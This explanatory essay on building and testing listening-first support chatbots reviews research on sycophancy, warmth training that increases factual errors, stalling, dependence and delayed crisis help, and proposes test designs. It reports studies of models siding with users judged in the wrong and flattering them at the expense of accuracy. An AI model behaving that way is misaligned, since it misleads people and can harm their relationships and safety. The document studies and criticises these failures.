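When a model holds back advice, the easiest thing to write instead is that the person is right. Telling users what they want to hear, at the expense of the truth or their own interests, is called sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured it in 11 models, including GPT-4o and several from the Llama 3 family. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong,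 the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average.

The researchers then tested the effects on 2,405 people in three experiments. In the most realistic one, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or questioned what they had done. Those with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better and were 13% more willing to use it again. High ratings and returning users are therefore poor evidence that a patient chatbot is helping people.

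In one of the experiments, a warm, human-like tone did not reliably change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so the influence came from the content. Cheng and colleagues also found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. A chatbot that listens by only reflecting what the user says ("So you felt you had no choice but to read her messages") may therefore seem to agree, even when the reply is meant to be neutral.

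The experiments were also limited because they compared an endorsing chatbot with a disapproving one and had no truly neutral version. Some of the difference may come from the disapproving chatbot making people more willing to apologise, and not only from the endorsing one making them less willing.

A reply can comfort someone without agreeing with them. Chi and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model, answer each of 2,991 Reddit posts once with no role, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. The nine behaviours they measured in the replies fell into three groups, Soothe (comforting the person), Reframe (offering another way to see the situation) and Endorse (agreeing with the person's account of who or what is to blame). How much a reply soothed the person was almost unrelated to how much it endorsed their account.

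Both roles made replies more soothing than the default. The friend role also led to more endorsing and less reframing, while the therapist role had the opposite effect. These shifts were small, at most about a fifth of a standard deviation, but a single line of prompt was enough to produce them. The result is a reason not to use "You are a close friend" as a prompt when a developer wants a chatbot to listen.

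Users may not notice the difference. Ninety-four members of the public rated the friend's and the therapist's replies as about equally helpful. By majority vote, they spotted only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained raters had found. The study covered only first replies, so it can't show whether agreement builds up over a long conversation. A tester can add endorsement to the coding sheet and check for it in the sixth reply as well as the first.

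### Training for warmth can cost accuracy

Training a model to be warm may itself have drawbacks. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies to sound warmer without changing their content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, and tested them on medical questions, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

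| Question | Extra errors after warmth training, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| By itself | 7.4 |
| With a statement that the user is sad | 11.9 |
| With a wrong belief from the user | 11.0 |
| With a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

(The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but these are the averages from its main analyses.)

The increase in errors was therefore largest for the people a supportive chatbot is meant to help. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same replies rewritten in a cold style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning by itself doesn't explain the errors. Telling models in a system prompt to be warm sometimes had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

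Standard tests of knowledge and mathematics mostly didn't reveal the problem, since four of the five warm models scored about the same as before. A developer who trains a model to be more patient should therefore also test it on some factual questions, asking each one both plainly and in a message from a user who is sad and believes a wrong answer.

Patience and warmth are different, though. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to use validating, informal, affectionate language, not to wait before giving advice. A model that learns to ask "What are you afraid would happen?" might not become less accurate at all. They didn't test this, but a developer could do so easily.

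### Accepting the feeling but not the plan

Suppose someone writes: "My sister left me out of Mum's birthday lunch. My brother rang to ask where I was and I just cried. She's turned the whole family against me. I'm going to post her private messages so everyone sees what she's like."

This message contains a feeling, a belief and a plan. The hurt is real, but the belief is false, or at least too broad, because the brother called to ask where the writer was. The plan would harm the sister and probably the writer too.

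A sycophantic reply accepts all three: "You have every right to be furious. She's poisoned your family against you, and people deserve to know." A reply that only reflects, such as "You feel she's turned everyone against you, and you want people to see it," is more careful, but the writer could easily take it as permission. A better reply treats each part differently:

| Sentence in the reply | What it does |
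|---|---|
| "Being left out of your own mum's birthday lunch must really hurt." | Validates the feeling |
| "But your brother rang to find out where you were, so it doesn't sound as if everyone's against you." | Questions the belief, using the writer's own evidence |
| "Please don't post her messages. You couldn't take that back, and it could turn people against you who aren't now." | Opposes the plan and says why |
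| "Do you know if your mum realised you hadn't been invited?" | Returns to exploring |

The third sentence gives advice the writer didn't ask for, but it isn't premature. Publishing the sister's messages is a bad idea regardless of why she acted as she did, and the writer may publish them before the next turn. Other advice, such as whether to ring the sister, can wait until the writer has answered the question about the mother.

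### Stalling, dependence and delay in a crisis

A chatbot that holds back advice can also keep asking questions because it has no rule for when to stop. The control set detects this only in first replies. To detect it later in a conversation, the tester can have some of the simulated people ask for advice in their fourth message and count how many more turns pass before they get any. One extra turn is fine if the chatbot needs an essential fact, but three extra turns are stalling, even if the questions are kind.

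Dependence takes longer to measure. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that talking to an AI made people more inclined to choose AI support later, even when they hadn't chosen it the first time. Part of the evidence came from asking people, right after a conversation of about 12 exchanges, whether they would rather take a significant emotional experience to a stranger or to an AI companion. This shift in preference doesn't show that people came to depend on a chatbot or saw less of their friends.

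Longer studies have trouble keeping participants. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a trial that asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, some for personal conversations and others for practical tasks. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished, and they may not be typical of the whole group. A developer running a similar study should ask participants how much time they spend with friends and family as well as in the app, and should follow up with those who drop out.

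Delay in a crisis is the most serious risk. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* surveyed patients seeking psychotherapy at a German university hospital. Of the 100 who answered an optional, open-ended question about their experiences, 17 mentioned turning to a chatbot in situations such as acute distress or suicidal thoughts. One had done so while planning a suicide attempt, to have someone to talk to. These were clinic patients who chose to answer, so the figure doesn't apply to chatbot users in general. But some people in danger will write to a chatbot even if it wasn't designed for crises, and it may reply with only a reflective question.

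The test should therefore include a third set, made up of conversations that involve danger. In some, the danger should be obvious from the start, and in others it should come up in the fourth or fifth message, after the chatbot has settled into listening. Even if the chatbot handles all 50 such conversations correctly, its true failure rate could be as high as 6%. With 300 conversations and no failures, that upper limit falls to 1%.

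Listening first doesn't have to create any of these risks, though critics of patient chatbots could fairly raise them all. A good counsellor who explores before advising will still answer a direct question, disagree with a client and call an ambulance. The therapists in Scholich and colleagues' study asked many questions but said they would be blunt in a crisis. In Chi and colleagues' experiment, the therapist role made replies both more comforting and less likely to endorse the person's version of events.

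Dependence on the chatbot is harder to rule out, because a chatbot that listens well gives people a good reason to come back. The chatbot can at least ask who else knows about the problem and help the person work out what to say to those people.
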